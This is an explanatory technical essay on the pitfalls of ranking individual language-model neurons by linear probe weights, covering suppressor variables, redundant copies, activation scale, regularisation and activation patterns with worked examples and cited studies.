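# Pitfalls of ranking individual neurons by probe weights

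## What a neuron ranking is and how one is made

A neural network turns each input into lists of numbers, called activations, layer by layer. A neuron is one position in such a list. A neuron ranking orders neurons by how much each one seems to matter for some property of the input, such as whether a noun is plural, a review is favourable, or a passage is in French. Researchers make rankings to learn where a network stores information, and sometimes in the hope of steering the network by editing a few neurons. Most often the ranking comes from a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict the property from the activations while the network stays unchanged.

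### Activations, neurons and probes

A transformer, now the standard type of language model, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector per token. Each layer takes that vector as input and adds another vector to it. The result after a given layer is the token's hidden state. In BERT, a 2018 Google model that much of this literature studies, the hidden state has 768 coordinates.

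Suppose we run a few thousand sentences through BERT and record the 768 activations at one of the middle layers for every noun, along with a label: singular for "dog", plural for "dogs". (BERT sometimes splits a word into several tokens; the usual fix is to average their vectors.) If a classifier can learn to tell the two groups apart, the activations contain information about grammatical number. A neuron ranking is an attempt to identify which of the 768 neurons carry that information.

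Authors differ on what counts as a neuron. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues, 2018) and *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection* (Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell, 2020) use the word for any dimension of a representation, so each of the 768 columns is a neuron. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) uses it only for certain numbers in the feed-forward block (MLP, for multilayer perceptron) of each transformer layer. This block multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number separately, and maps the results back into the hidden state. The neurons are the numbers straight after the nonlinear function. There are more of them than there are hidden-state coordinates. The smallest model in the paper, for example, has a hidden state of 512 numbers and 2,048 MLP neurons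 in each of its six layers.

The choice matters because the axes of a hidden state are close to arbitrary. If we multiply every hidden state by a rotation matrix $R$, and change the matrices that read from and write to the hidden states to undo the rotation, the network computes essentially the same outputs. A probe with weights $w$ keeps the same accuracy if its weights become $Rw$, but the ranking can change completely. For example, if one neuron of a pair encodes grammatical number and the probe weights are (1, 0), a 45-degree rotation changes them to about (0.71, 0.71), and a researcher would then report that both neurons encode number.

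MLP neurons can't be rotated freely in the same way, because the nonlinear function acts on each unit separately and a rotation beforehand would change the result. Gurnee and colleagues also tested this by experiment. In the early layers of a one-billion-parameter model, they looked for single neurons that respond to compound words such as "social security", then repeated the search after multiplying the activations by a random matrix. The original neurons predicted the compounds better than the scrambled coordinates did. They acknowledge that quirks of the training algorithm may still favour some coordinates of the hidden state. A ranking of BERT's 768 columns can therefore still mean something, but a claim like "this neuron encodes plurality" needs more evidence there than it does for an MLP unit.

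The usual probe is linear. For a noun with hidden state $h$ it computes

$$p(\text{plural}\mid h)=\sigma\Big(b+\sum_{j=1}^{768} w_j h_j\Big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}},$$

and training adjusts the 768 weights $w_j$ and the constant $b$ until the predictions fit the labels. Neuron $j$ enters the prediction only through the product $w_j h_j$. That is the whole attraction of a linear probe for this purpose: it seems to come with a price list, one number per neuron.

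### The usual recipe and four claims

*On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) describes the common approach to ranking neurons. In the simplest version, researchers train a probe on all 768 neurons and order the neurons by the absolute value of their weights. They then train a new probe on only the top $k$ neurons, say ten, and report its accuracy on words held out from training, usually for several values of $k$. They take high accuracy at small $k$ as a sign that the ranking is good.

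In a typical result, Dalvi and colleagues trained a probe to predict English parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) from the 2,000 neurons of a translation network. The probe reached 93.5% accuracy with all the neurons and 89.1% when retrained on only the top tenth of the ranking.

People use a result like this to support four different claims, and it helps to keep them apart:

1. The property is decodable from these neurons: a probe can predict it from their activations alone.
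2. The list would come out the same again, with another sample of words, another training run or another reasonable method.
3. The network uses these neurons: changing them changes what the network does about the property, so that it predicts "dog" where it would have predicted "dogs".
4. Only these neurons matter: the others neither hold the property nor do any of the work.

Of the properties listed, the accuracy figure directly measures only decodability. Dalvi and colleagues also retrained the probe on the bottom tenth of their ranking, and it still reached 80.6%, so the top tenth did not hold all the relevant information. The accuracy figure cannot show whether another run would give the same ranking, because it comes from only one, or whether the network uses the neurons, because nobody ran the rest of the network to get it.

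One of the four claims can be true of a neuron while the other three are false. Suppose two of the 768 neurons carry nearly identical copies of grammatical number, so neither is its only holder, and the later layers of BERT use only one of them. A probe on either neuron predicts number well, and which one ranks higher may depend on the sample of nouns. A researcher who ranks the unused copy first is right that number can be decoded from it but wrong about the other three claims.

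### How the rules score a neuron

The recipe leaves open how to get from activations to an order. Several rules compete, and they reward different things.

Dalvi and colleagues take the order from a probe's weights, with an elastic-net penalty on those weights during training. With $l_i$ for the label of word $i$ and $\theta$ for the weights, they minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_i \log P_\theta(l_i\mid x_i)+\lambda_1\lVert\theta\rVert_1+\lambda_2\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2 .$$

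The sum on the left is the prediction error. The L1 term adds up the absolute weights, the L2 term adds up their squares, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how strongly each term counts. Suppose two neurons are identical and the probe needs a total weight of 1 on the pair. The L1 term is 1 for any split, such as (1, 0) or (0.5, 0.5). The L2 term is 1 for the first split and 0.5 for the second, so L2 favours the even split. In general, L1 pushes most weights to zero and leaves a few large ones, while L2 spreads weight across groups of similar neurons. Dalvi and colleagues wanted both effects because they expected a network to contain single specialised neurons as well as groups.

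For singular versus plural, the ranking then orders neurons by absolute weight. With more labels, Dalvi and colleagues sort the neurons separately for each label, take the top neurons that make up 1% of each label's total weight, and raise that percentage step by step, adding neurons to a common list as they appear. Antverg and Belinkov noticed that this gives every label the same number of places, even if one label has ten important neurons and another has two. They instead rank neurons by average absolute weight across labels, and use this simpler method in their experiments.

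The rule requires one training run for each setting of the penalties. Dalvi and colleagues tried nine values of each penalty, 81 combinations in all, and chose $10^{-5}$ for both, which gave 93.4% accuracy, against 94.0% with no penalty. The rule ranks neurons by what they contribute alongside all the others, to the extent that the weights reflect this, but a weight can also be large for reasons that have little to do with the information a neuron carries.

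A second use of weights separates choosing the neurons from predicting with them. Gurnee and colleagues train a probe on all neurons with an L1 penalty, keep the $k$ neurons with the largest absolute weights, discard that probe, and train a fresh logistic regression on the chosen $k$:

$$S=\text{top-}k\text{ of }|w_j|,\qquad \hat w=\arg\min_{w\in\mathbb{R}^k}\ -\sum_i\log P_w(l_i\mid h_{i,S})+\lambda_2\lVert w\rVert_2^2 .$$

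The second step refits the probe because L1 shrinks every weight it keeps, so the first probe predicts worse than a refitted probe on the same neurons. The L2 term in the second step is a common software default; Gurnee and colleagues specify only a logistic regression. They also describe a slower variant that alternates the two steps, training with an elastic net, dropping some neurons, and training again on the rest until one neuron remains. Both versions favour a short list without near-duplicates, but Gurnee and colleagues concede that an important neuron can miss the list because another neuron made it redundant on that dataset.

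Torroba Hennigen and colleagues distrusted weights and selected on performance. Their rule adds neurons one at a time, each chosen because it most improves a classifier's predictions given the neurons already in the set. With an ordinary probe this is painfully slow, because every candidate set needs its own training run. Picking 50 neurons out of 768 takes on the order of 38,400 runs for a single property. (Antverg and Belinkov put the cost of a full greedy ranking with a linear probe at $768!$ runs, but that is the number of possible orderings; the greedy search needs $768+767+\dots+1=295{,}296$.)

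Their way round this is to assume that the activations follow a multivariate normal distribution for each label value $v$:

$$p(h\mid v)=\mathcal{N}(h\mid \mu_v,\Sigma_v),\qquad p(v\mid h)=\frac{p(h\mid v)\,p(v)}{\sum_{v'}p(h\mid v')\,p(v')} .$$

For grammatical number that means one mean vector and one covariance matrix for the singular nouns and another pair for the plural nouns. The useful fact is that the model for any subset of neurons is already inside the model for all of them: delete the entries of $\mu_v$ and the rows and columns of $\Sigma_v$ that belong to the other neurons. One fit therefore serves every subset. Starting from the empty set $C_0$, the rule repeats

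$$j_{t+1}=\arg\max_{j\notin C_t}\ \sum_n \log p\big(v^{(n)}\mid h^{(n)}_{C_t\cup\{j\}}\big)$$

on words that played no part in the fit, until it has 50 neurons. They add a Bayesian prior to keep the covariance matrices usable when there are more neurons than examples.

This rule favours neurons that add information to what the list already holds. It can also select a neuron whose average is the same for singular and plural but whose spread differs, a difference that a linear probe on that neuron alone cannot use. Its weak point is the assumption that activations are normally distributed. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues show a pair of informative neurons whose joint distribution is visibly not normal and which their rule did not favour. They also report that the estimated information starts to fall after a certain number of neurons. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022), which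 proposes a successor, reports the same decline. Adding neurons cannot reduce the information available about a word, so the decline must come from the classifier.

Antverg and Belinkov proposed a rule with no classifier in it, under the name Probeless. Compute the average activation vector $q(z)$ for each label value $z$, and score the neurons by

$$r=\sum_{z,z'}\lvert q(z)-q(z')\rvert ,$$

taken coordinate by coordinate. For number this is the gap between the plural average and the singular average, up to a constant factor. The cost is some averaging and a sort. Some care is needed with the absolute value, which Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, leave out of their formula for the same rule. A neuron that drops sharply on plurals would come near the top of the absolute ranking and at the very bottom of the signed one.

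The difference in means ignores spread. It ranks a neuron whose averages differ by 2 and whose values have a standard deviation of 10 above one whose averages differ by 1 and whose values have a standard deviation of 0.5. But if both are normally distributed, a threshold halfway between the averages classifies about 54% of nouns correctly with the first neuron and 84% with the second.

Like the difference in means, several other scores judge each neuron in isolation. The F-statistic fixes the problem just described by dividing the variation between the classes by the variation within them. Mutual information measures how much knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the label, so it picks up patterns that are not a simple shift up or down. Fan and colleagues include a rule that marks a neuron as "on" above some threshold and divides the number of words where the neuron is on and the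 concept is present by the number where at least one of these holds. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) scores MLP units by average precision, following a 2020 proposal by Suau and colleagues. This method sorts the inputs from highest to lowest activation, computes the share of positives so far at each positive example, and averages those shares. If the four nouns with the highest activations are plural, plural, singular, and plural, in that order, and there are no other plurals, the score is $(1+1+\tfrac34)/3\approx 0.92$. Because the highest activations come first, a neuron that becomes inactive on plurals scores badly, even if it does so every time.

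These rules are easy to compute and explain, and a neuron's score does not depend on which other neurons are in the pool. So they cannot measure how useful neurons are in combination, and ten neurons that all carry the same information can fill the top ten places.

### Why no rule guarantees the best subset

What everybody would like is the set of $k$ neurons that predicts the property best. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues write it as

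$$C^\star=\arg\max_{C\subseteq\{1,\dots,d\},\ |C|\le k}\ \sum_n\log p_{\theta_C}\big(v^{(n)}\mid h^{(n)}_C\big),$$

with separate probe parameters $\theta_C$ for each candidate set. There are 294,528 pairs among 768 neurons and roughly $2\times10^{22}$ sets of ten. Trying them all is out of the question, and no clever shortcut is available in general, because the problem is NP-hard: no known algorithm solves every instance in time that grows only polynomially with the number of neurons, and most computer scientists expect that none exists.

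Rankings have another limitation that unlimited computing time would not remove. The top two neurons of a ranking always include the top one, but the best pair need not include the best single neuron. Let $y$ be $+1$ for plural and $-1$ for singular, and let $n$ be an unrelated signal with a standard normal distribution. Neuron A equals $y$ plus its own noise with standard deviation 0.5, neuron B equals $y+2n$, and neuron C equals $n$. Alone, A classifies about 98% of nouns correctly, B about 69%, and C does no better than chance. But $B-2C=y$, so B and C together are perfect, whereas adding either of them to A gains almost nothing. No ranking is right for both $k=1$ and $k=2$, because it must put A first to be right for $k=1$, and then its top two cannot be B and C. The greedy rule picks A, then B, and becomes perfect only when it adds C at the third step. Every rule that scores neurons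 alone puts C last.

For small $k$ an exact search is sometimes feasible. Gurnee and colleagues train a classifier with at most $k$ nonzero weights using a cutting-plane method, which rules out many subsets of neurons at once and can prove that no other choice of $k$ neurons gives a lower training loss. To keep the search short, they first cut each layer to the 50 neurons with the largest difference in means, so the proof covers only subsets of those 50. A neuron like C, which has no difference in means, would be removed before the search. They also stopped the solver after 60 seconds, a limit it often reached before completing the proof.

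They compared the rules on more than 100 features in seven models, taking the best layer each time. The figures below are F1 scores on unseen data and running times in seconds. F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positives found, and a perfect score is 1.

| Rule | F1 with 1 neuron | F1 with 8 neurons | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
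| Difference in means | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| L1 weights, then refit | 0.818 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| Exact search with time limit | 0.831 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

The L1 rule beats the "optimal" search at eight neurons, presumably because the search was cut to 50 neurons and had a time limit. At one neuron, the rule that takes the least compute does as well as any other. I would not draw strong conclusions from how close the rows are, though, because one of the rules being compared, difference in means, had already picked the neurons that all of them chose from. The exact search started from the top 50 by that measure, and the other rules started from the top 1,024.

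### From the sentiment neuron to 2026

Much of the practice's appeal comes from a single unit. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units to predict the next byte of 82 million Amazon product reviews. They then fitted a logistic regression with an L1 penalty on the units to classify reviews as positive or negative. When they inspected the units' contributions, they found that one unit tracked sentiment almost by itself. A threshold on that unit classified 92.30% of film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units together. When they fixed the unit at a positive or negative value while the network wrote text, the reviews were mostly favourable or unfavourable to match.

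That was a strong case because it covered both decodability and use. Radford and colleagues also suggested that this one unit held nearly everything the network retained about sentiment. The comparison does not establish this, because it does not show how well the other 4,095 units would have done without that unit.

Dalvi and colleagues turned this chance discovery into a procedure for any labelled property, and applied it to recurrent translation and language models. Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) applied the method to pre-trained transformers in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*. They found that small subsets of neurons could predict linguistic properties, with word structure concentrated in fewer neurons than syntax. The same year, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues studied 36 languages and estimated that about 35 of BERT's 768 neurons could predict an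 average grammatical attribute. Antverg and Belinkov published their criticism in 2021. In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues extended the search to MLP neurons in models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, and recommended following up any probe result with other evidence.

Researchers have since kept looking for neurons tied to particular properties, with targets more ambitious than grammar, including, in 2025, hallucination, a language model's tendency to state falsehoods as fact. They also use a wider range of scoring rules. Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, used mutual information to look for neurons tied to medical diagnosis codes in TabPFN, a model for tables of data, and found a statistically significant match in two of four prediction tasks. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) ranks language-specific neurons in 17 models by activation times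 gradient, which estimates how much the output would change if the neuron went to zero. As a check, it repeats the ranking using differences in activation between languages. None of the three 2026 rankings described here orders neurons by a probe's weights, but each still produces a short list of neurons labeled with a property, and people can make the same four claims about it.

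## Reading the weights: why a large weight can mislead

Ranking neurons by $|w_j|$ can mislead because a neuron's weight depends on more than how much the neuron reveals about the property. It also depends on the noise the neuron shares with other neurons, the number of near-copies it has, the scale of its activations, and the penalty the researcher set during training.

### Neurons that cancel noise

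Take grammatical number again, with $s=+1$ for a plural noun and $s=-1$ for a singular one. Let $d$ be something unrelated to number, say how common the noun is, that follows a normal distribution with variance 4. Two neurons have the activations

$$x_1=s+d,\qquad x_2=d .$$

The disturbance has a standard deviation of 2 and the signal has size 1, so thresholding $x_1$ alone at zero classifies $\Phi(1/2)\approx 69\%$ of nouns correctly, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Neuron $x_2$ has the same distribution for singular and plural nouns, so alone it classifies 50% correctly. But $x_1-x_2=s$, so a linear probe with weights $(1,-1)$ makes no errors, and ranking by absolute weight ties the two neurons for first place.

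Statisticians call $x_2$ a suppressor because it carries no information about the label on its own but improves the prediction by cancelling noise in another variable. (Neuron C in the earlier example of a perfect pair was also a suppressor.) Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, described the problem for brain recordings, where researchers also tended to take a large classifier weight on an electrode as a sign that activity there relates to the task. In one of their examples, channel 1 averages 1.5 in one condition and −1.5 in the other, channel 2 averages zero in both, and the noise in the two channels has variances of 1.02 and 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30. The optimal weights are proportional to $(1,2)$, so the suppressor gets twice the weight of the only channel that responds to the condition.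 Adding it raises accuracy from about 93% with channel 1 alone to about 99%.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (XAI is short for explainable AI), derived the general rule for two variables. If the noise in the informative neuron has standard deviation $\sigma_1$, the suppressor has standard deviation $\sigma_2$, and the two correlate at $c$, then the best weights satisfy

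$$\frac{w_2}{w_1}=-\,c\,\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_2}.$$

The suppressor ranks first whenever $|c|\sigma_1>\sigma_2$, and the ratio of its weight to the other neuron's has no upper limit. At a correlation of 0.5, a suppressor with a quarter of the other neuron's noise gets twice its weight.

Deleting a suppressor neuron from the probe does not reveal that it is a suppressor. In the example with weights $(1,-1)$, setting the weight of $x_2$ to zero drops accuracy from 100% to 69%, which makes $x_2$ look important. Wilming and colleagues show that shuffling the suppressor's values across examples has the same effect, and in their model raises the squared error by exactly twice as much as deletion does. Both checks show that the probe's accuracy depends on $x_2$, but they don't test whether $x_2$ has anything to do with number.

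Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* by training logistic regressions on generated 8-by-8 images, 800 at a time. They placed a class signal in the upper left and lower left corners and a distractor in the upper left and upper right. The classifiers put substantial weight on the upper right corner, where only the distractor was present, even when the signal was strong enough for near-perfect accuracy.

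Results from synthetic images may not carry over to language models, but *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer et al., 2022) reports the same divergence inside neural networks, where the weights of a concept classifier pick up unrelated signals and point away from the concept's own direction. How often a suppressor reaches the top of a real neuron ranking is unknown, and Wilming and colleagues expect this to vary considerably between applications. Using a sparse probe doesn't prevent the problem, as *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming et al., 2026) points out. An L1 penalty removes neurons that the probe can do without, but the probe above loses 31 points of accuracy without $x_2$.

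### Copies of the same signal

A network can hold the same information in several places. Suppose activations are normally distributed and ten neurons are exact copies of one another. Each averages 2 higher on plural nouns than on singular ones, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class, so any one of them can classify 84% of nouns correctly. An eleventh neuron, independent of the rest, has the same standard deviation but a difference of only 0.5, so it classifies 60% correctly. The best logistic probe has a total weight of 2.0 on the ten copies and 0.5 on the eleventh neuron.

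The penalty determines how the copies share the total weight of 2.0, because every split fits the data equally well. A light L2 penalty favours an even split, so each of the ten copies gets 0.2 and the lone neuron, at 0.5, ranks first. A researcher who keeps only the top neuron gets a probe with 60% accuracy, although any of the ten copies would have done better. The elastic net used by Dalvi and colleagues also splits the weight evenly among exact copies, because it includes an L2 term.

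Under L1 alone, every way of splitting the weight among the copies has the same penalty, and a solver that adjusts one weight at a time puts all of it on the copy it reaches first, usually the one with the lowest index. If the copies are only approximate, noise in the sample determines which copies get the weight. With no penalty, gradient descent gives the ten copies identical updates, so their final order depends on their random starting weights.

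The rules that do not sort by weight rank the same eleven neurons differently. The greedy rule picks one copy and then the lone neuron, because the other nine copies add nothing to the first. The difference in means is 2.0 for every copy and 0.5 for the lone neuron, so ranking by it puts all ten copies first.

| Rule | Places of the ten copies | Place of the lone neuron | Accuracy of the top neuron |
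|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, light L2 | 2 to 11 | 1 | 60% |
| Weights, L1 | one copy 1st, the rest at zero | 2 | 84% |
| Greedy | one copy 1st, the rest 3 to 11 | 2 | 84% |
| Difference in means | 1 to 10 | 11 | 84% |

Which list is useful depends on the claim. L1 and the greedy rule give the shortest list that predicts well, since their top two neurons reach 85%, as good as all eleven together. Removing number from the layer requires all ten copies, and only the difference in means ranks them at the top. The L1 list is the easiest to misread because it gives zero weight to nine neurons that carry exactly as much information as the copy it selects. Real neurons are rarely exact copies, so the overlap between L1 and L2 lists in practice has to be measured.

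### The units of a neuron

If we multiply a neuron's activations by 10 and divide the weights that later layers apply to it by 10, the network computes the same outputs and the neuron holds the same information. But an unpenalised probe's weight on that neuron becomes 10 times smaller, so the neuron ranks lower.

A neuron's scale also distorts the ranking by difference in means, but in the opposite direction. Suppose neuron A's mean activation differs by 2 between the classes, with a standard deviation of 1, and neuron B's differs by 20, with a standard deviation of 10. Each neuron alone classifies 84% of nouns correctly. If they are independent, the best weights are 2.0 for A and 0.2 for B, so ranking by weight puts A first by a factor of ten, while ranking by difference in means puts B first by the same factor.

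Activation scales can differ greatly between models. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) measured the average variance of a hidden-state coordinate within a class. It was about 0.01 in a LLaMA model (a typical standard deviation of 0.1) and between 4,000 and 7,000 in a Gemma model (60 to 80). Neither raw weights nor penalties are therefore comparable between the two models, and a value of $\lambda$ that greatly shrinks the weights in LLaMA would have little effect in Gemma. Within a single model, L1 and L2 penalties also work against low-variance neurons, because these need larger weights to make the same contribution.

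The usual fix is to standardise each neuron's activations before training, by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. A weight on standardised activations equals the raw weight times the neuron's standard deviation, so A and B now get equal weights, as they should. Suppressors still get large weights. In the first example, $x_1$ and $x_2$ have standard deviations of about 2.24 and 2, and their standardised weights are 2.24 and −2.00. Standardising also scales up neurons that hardly vary, so a neuron whose activations differ only in the sixth decimal place, perhaps through rounding, has the same variance in training as the rest.

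### Quiet directions

Even if every neuron has unit variance, a combination of neurons can have much less. For example, if two neurons each have variance 1 and correlate at 0.999, their difference has a variance of only 0.002. Training without a penalty tends to put large weights on such low-variance combinations. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) shows why with a short derivation for a probe that predicts a quantity, such as a year, by least squares.

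Subtract the averages from the activations and from the target. Then describe the activations by their principal components, directions along which they are uncorrelated with one another. Because the squared error has no cross terms between uncorrelated directions, training sets the weight on each direction separately. Let $z_j$ be the coordinate of example $j$ along one direction and $f_j$ its target. The weight $w$ on that direction minimises

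$$\sum_{j=1}^{n}(wz_j-f_j)^2+\lambda w^2 .$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $w\,(\sum_j z_j^2+\lambda)=\sum_j z_jf_j$, and dividing both sides by $n$ gives

$$w=\frac{\operatorname{cov}(z,f)}{\operatorname{var}(z)+\lambda/n}.$$

Without a penalty, the weight on a direction is its covariance with the target divided by its variance, $\sigma_z^2$. In a finite sample, a direction unrelated to the target still has some covariance with it by chance, typically about $\sigma_z\sigma_f/\sqrt n$. Dividing by $\sigma_z^2$ gives a weight of about $\sigma_f/(\sigma_z\sqrt n)$, which grows without limit as $\sigma_z$ approaches zero.

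Suppose there are 8,000 examples and the target has a standard deviation of 1. A useful direction with variance 4 and covariance 1 with the target gets a weight of 0.25. A useless direction with a standard deviation of 0.01 has a covariance of about 0.00011 with the target by chance, and gets a weight of about 1.1. The useless direction moves each prediction by only about 0.011, so it barely affects the probe's accuracy, but its weight is more than four times that of the useful direction. With $\lambda=800$ ($\lambda/n=0.1$), the useful weight falls to 0.24 and the useless one to about 0.001.

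A neuron's weight is the sum, over all directions, of the direction's weight times the neuron's coordinate in that direction. For the pair of near-copies, the direction of their difference gets a weight of about 0.35 by chance. This raises one neuron's weight by about 0.25 and lowers the other's by the same amount, a change as large as the whole weight on the useful direction.

### How the penalty changes the list

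As $\lambda$ grows, the variance in the denominator matters less and less, and every direction's weight approaches $(n/\lambda)\operatorname{cov}(z,f)$. The whole weight vector then points along the covariance between the activations and the target. With two classes, let $f=1$ for plural and 0 for singular, let $\pi$ be the share of plurals, and let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ be a neuron's averages on plurals and singulars. Its covariance with the label is

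$$\pi\mu_1-\pi\big(\pi\mu_1+(1-\pi)\mu_0\big)=\pi(1-\pi)(\mu_1-\mu_0).$$

The factor $\pi(1-\pi)$ is the same for every neuron, so a heavily penalised probe ranks neurons by their difference in means, as Antverg and Belinkov's rule does. Logistic regression has the same limit, because when all weights are close to zero it predicts nearly the same probability for every word, which makes each neuron's weight proportional to its covariance with the label.

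So the L2 penalty moves the list from one rule to the other. In the suppressor example the least-squares weights are proportional to $(4+\lambda/n,\,-4)$:

| $\lambda/n$ | Weight of $x_2$ relative to $x_1$ | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.0 | 100% |
| 1 | −0.8 | 99% |
| 4 | −0.5 | 84% |
| 36 | −0.1 | 71% |
| no limit (difference in means) | 0 | 69% |

As the penalty grows, the suppressor falls in the ranking and the probe becomes less accurate. The ranking of the eleven neurons in the second example also changes. Each copy's weight is proportional to $2/(10+\lambda/n)$ and the lone neuron's to $0.5/(1+\lambda/n)$, so the lone neuron ranks first until $\lambda/n$ reaches 2, and beyond that the copies rank above it. The 81 penalty settings that Dalvi and colleagues tried therefore gave, in effect, 81 candidate rankings.

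Choosing a probe's penalty by accuracy may not give the best direction for steering. Sadeghi and Becker varied the penalty in three language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. As the penalty grows, the direction moves from a covariance-adjusted discriminant to the plain difference in means. They measured how well each direction detected a concept and how strongly it steered the model when added to the hidden state, with the disturbance to unrelated text held fixed. Detection was best when the penalty was about equal to the average within-class variance. At that penalty, a random positive example scored higher than a random negative one 96 to 98% of the time, compared with 60 to 89% for the difference in means. Steering was best with penalties 10 to 316 times larger.

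How much this mattered depended on the concept. For truthfulness, the best detector shifted the model's answers only 21 to 64% as much as the difference in means did, but for sentiment it steered about as well. The directions came from a formula rather than from training, so the numbers apply only roughly to trained probes.

### A test of unpenalised probes

Emneby and colleagues then tested whether the directions that unpenalised training favours have any effect in a network. They studied directions in activation space, not single neurons, but a weight ranking is derived from such a direction.

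Their first network is a four-layer transformer that other researchers had trained to predict sequences from a simple random process with three hidden states. To predict well, the network must track how probable each hidden state is, and the probe reads those probabilities from the activations. The second is Llama-2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model, where the probe predicts the birth years of 8,000 named people from the 4,096 activations at the last token of each name.

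Directions in Llama-2-7B were tested by swapping activation components between people. For example, the model was given the name of someone born in the 1920s, and the activation's component along the direction was replaced with its value for someone born in the 1980s. The intervention loss is the average squared gap between the decade the model then predicted and the second person's decade of birth. In the small transformer, the activations were instead pushed towards chosen probabilities, and the network's next-symbol predictions were compared with the correct ones. The reference method was distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction on the outcomes of swaps rather than on decoding.

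| Network | Direction | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | No penalty | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 89.8° |
| Small transformer | L2 penalty | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 28.9° |
| Small transformer | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | No penalty | 0.067 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B | L2 penalty | 0.25 | 7.1 | 26.3° |
| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 0° |

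In both networks, the unpenalised probe decodes best, but intervening on its direction has almost no effect. In Llama-2-7B, this intervention scores 13.7, exactly what the model scores without intervention. The probe's direction is nearly at right angles to the one DAS found. In the small transformer, 91.5% of the probe's squared weight lies on a single direction with a variance of $10^{-18}$. In Llama-2-7B, a DAS search among the 100 principal components with the largest probe weights, run in case these worked only in combination, found no direction that moved the prediction.

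Testing the probe on new data only sometimes reveals the fault. On held-out names, the unpenalised Llama probe's loss rose from 0.05 to 0.38, while the penalised probe's stayed near 0.27. In the small transformer, the unpenalised probe predicted held-out sequences more than ten times better than the penalised one (0.00043 against 0.0049), but still had no effect on the output. A real covariance can recur in every sample along a direction that the network does not use.

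In Llama-2-7B, the best penalised direction largely ignores the top principal component, even though the variance along that component is 25,570, about 6,700 times the variance along the penalised direction. The penalty therefore does not simply select the direction with the most variance. But the penalised results call for caution, because Emneby and colleagues picked the penalty that gave the lowest intervention loss and then used the same intervention test to measure its success. Even so, the swap only halved the loss in Llama-2-7B. The evidence covers one language model and one property, and the theory covers probes that predict quantities, whereas most neuron rankings come from classifiers.

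The negative result can be applied to neuron rankings more safely than the positive one. If the weight vector is nearly at right angles to the direction the network uses, there is no particular reason to think the neurons with the largest weights matter. A vector 26 degrees away is much better, but the gap is still large enough to change the order of the top ten neurons.

### Turning weights into patterns

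Haufe and colleagues proposed a remedy in their paper on brain recordings. They call a weight vector a filter, because it describes how to combine the channels so as to recover the signal. Someone looking for the neurons that respond to number wants something else, which they call an activation pattern: how much each neuron's activation changes, on average, when the recovered signal changes by one unit. For a probe with output $\hat s=w^\top h$ and activations with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the pattern is

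$$a=\frac{\Sigma w}{\operatorname{var}(\hat s)},\qquad\text{so that}\qquad a_j=\frac{\operatorname{cov}(h_j,\hat s)}{\operatorname{var}(\hat s)} .$$

In the first example, $x_1$ has variance 5, $x_2$ has variance 4, and their covariance is 4. With $w=(1,-1)$, the product $\Sigma w$ is $(5-4,\;4-4)=(1,0)$, so the suppressor's score is zero. If the neurons are uncorrelated, each pattern entry is the weight times the neuron's variance, up to a common factor. If their variances are also equal, ranking by weight gives the same order as ranking by pattern entry, and the weights need no correction. Neurons in the same layer rarely meet either condition.

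The correction works on the images that Wilming, Budding and colleagues generated, where the pattern recovered both corners with a signal and did not highlight the right half of the image. The pattern is also more stable than the weights. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compares probes that differ only in which fifth of the questions the researchers held out. For the least similar pair of the five, the median cosine similarity between the weight vectors was 0.82 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.84 in Qwen 2.5 7B, while between the patterns it was 0.99 in both models.

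For an unpenalised least-squares probe, however, Haufe and colleagues note that the pattern is exactly the covariance between each neuron and the label. With two classes, this is again the difference in means, and Sadeghi and Becker derive the same result for the discriminant. Correcting such a probe this way therefore produces a ranking that could have been computed without a probe. The pattern of a logistic or penalised probe can differ somewhat because it is based on the probe's output rather than the true labels. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) argue in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* for keeping that distinction, since a score computed from the labels would explain the task rather than the classifier.

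The pattern shares the other weaknesses of the difference in means. It changes with a neuron's units, and ten copies of the top-ranked neuron would fill the top ten places. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviations gives a correlation, which does not depend on units. In the images, however, the correlation scores were less reliable than the covariance scores, because the distractor in the upper left corner lowered the correlation there without lowering the covariance.

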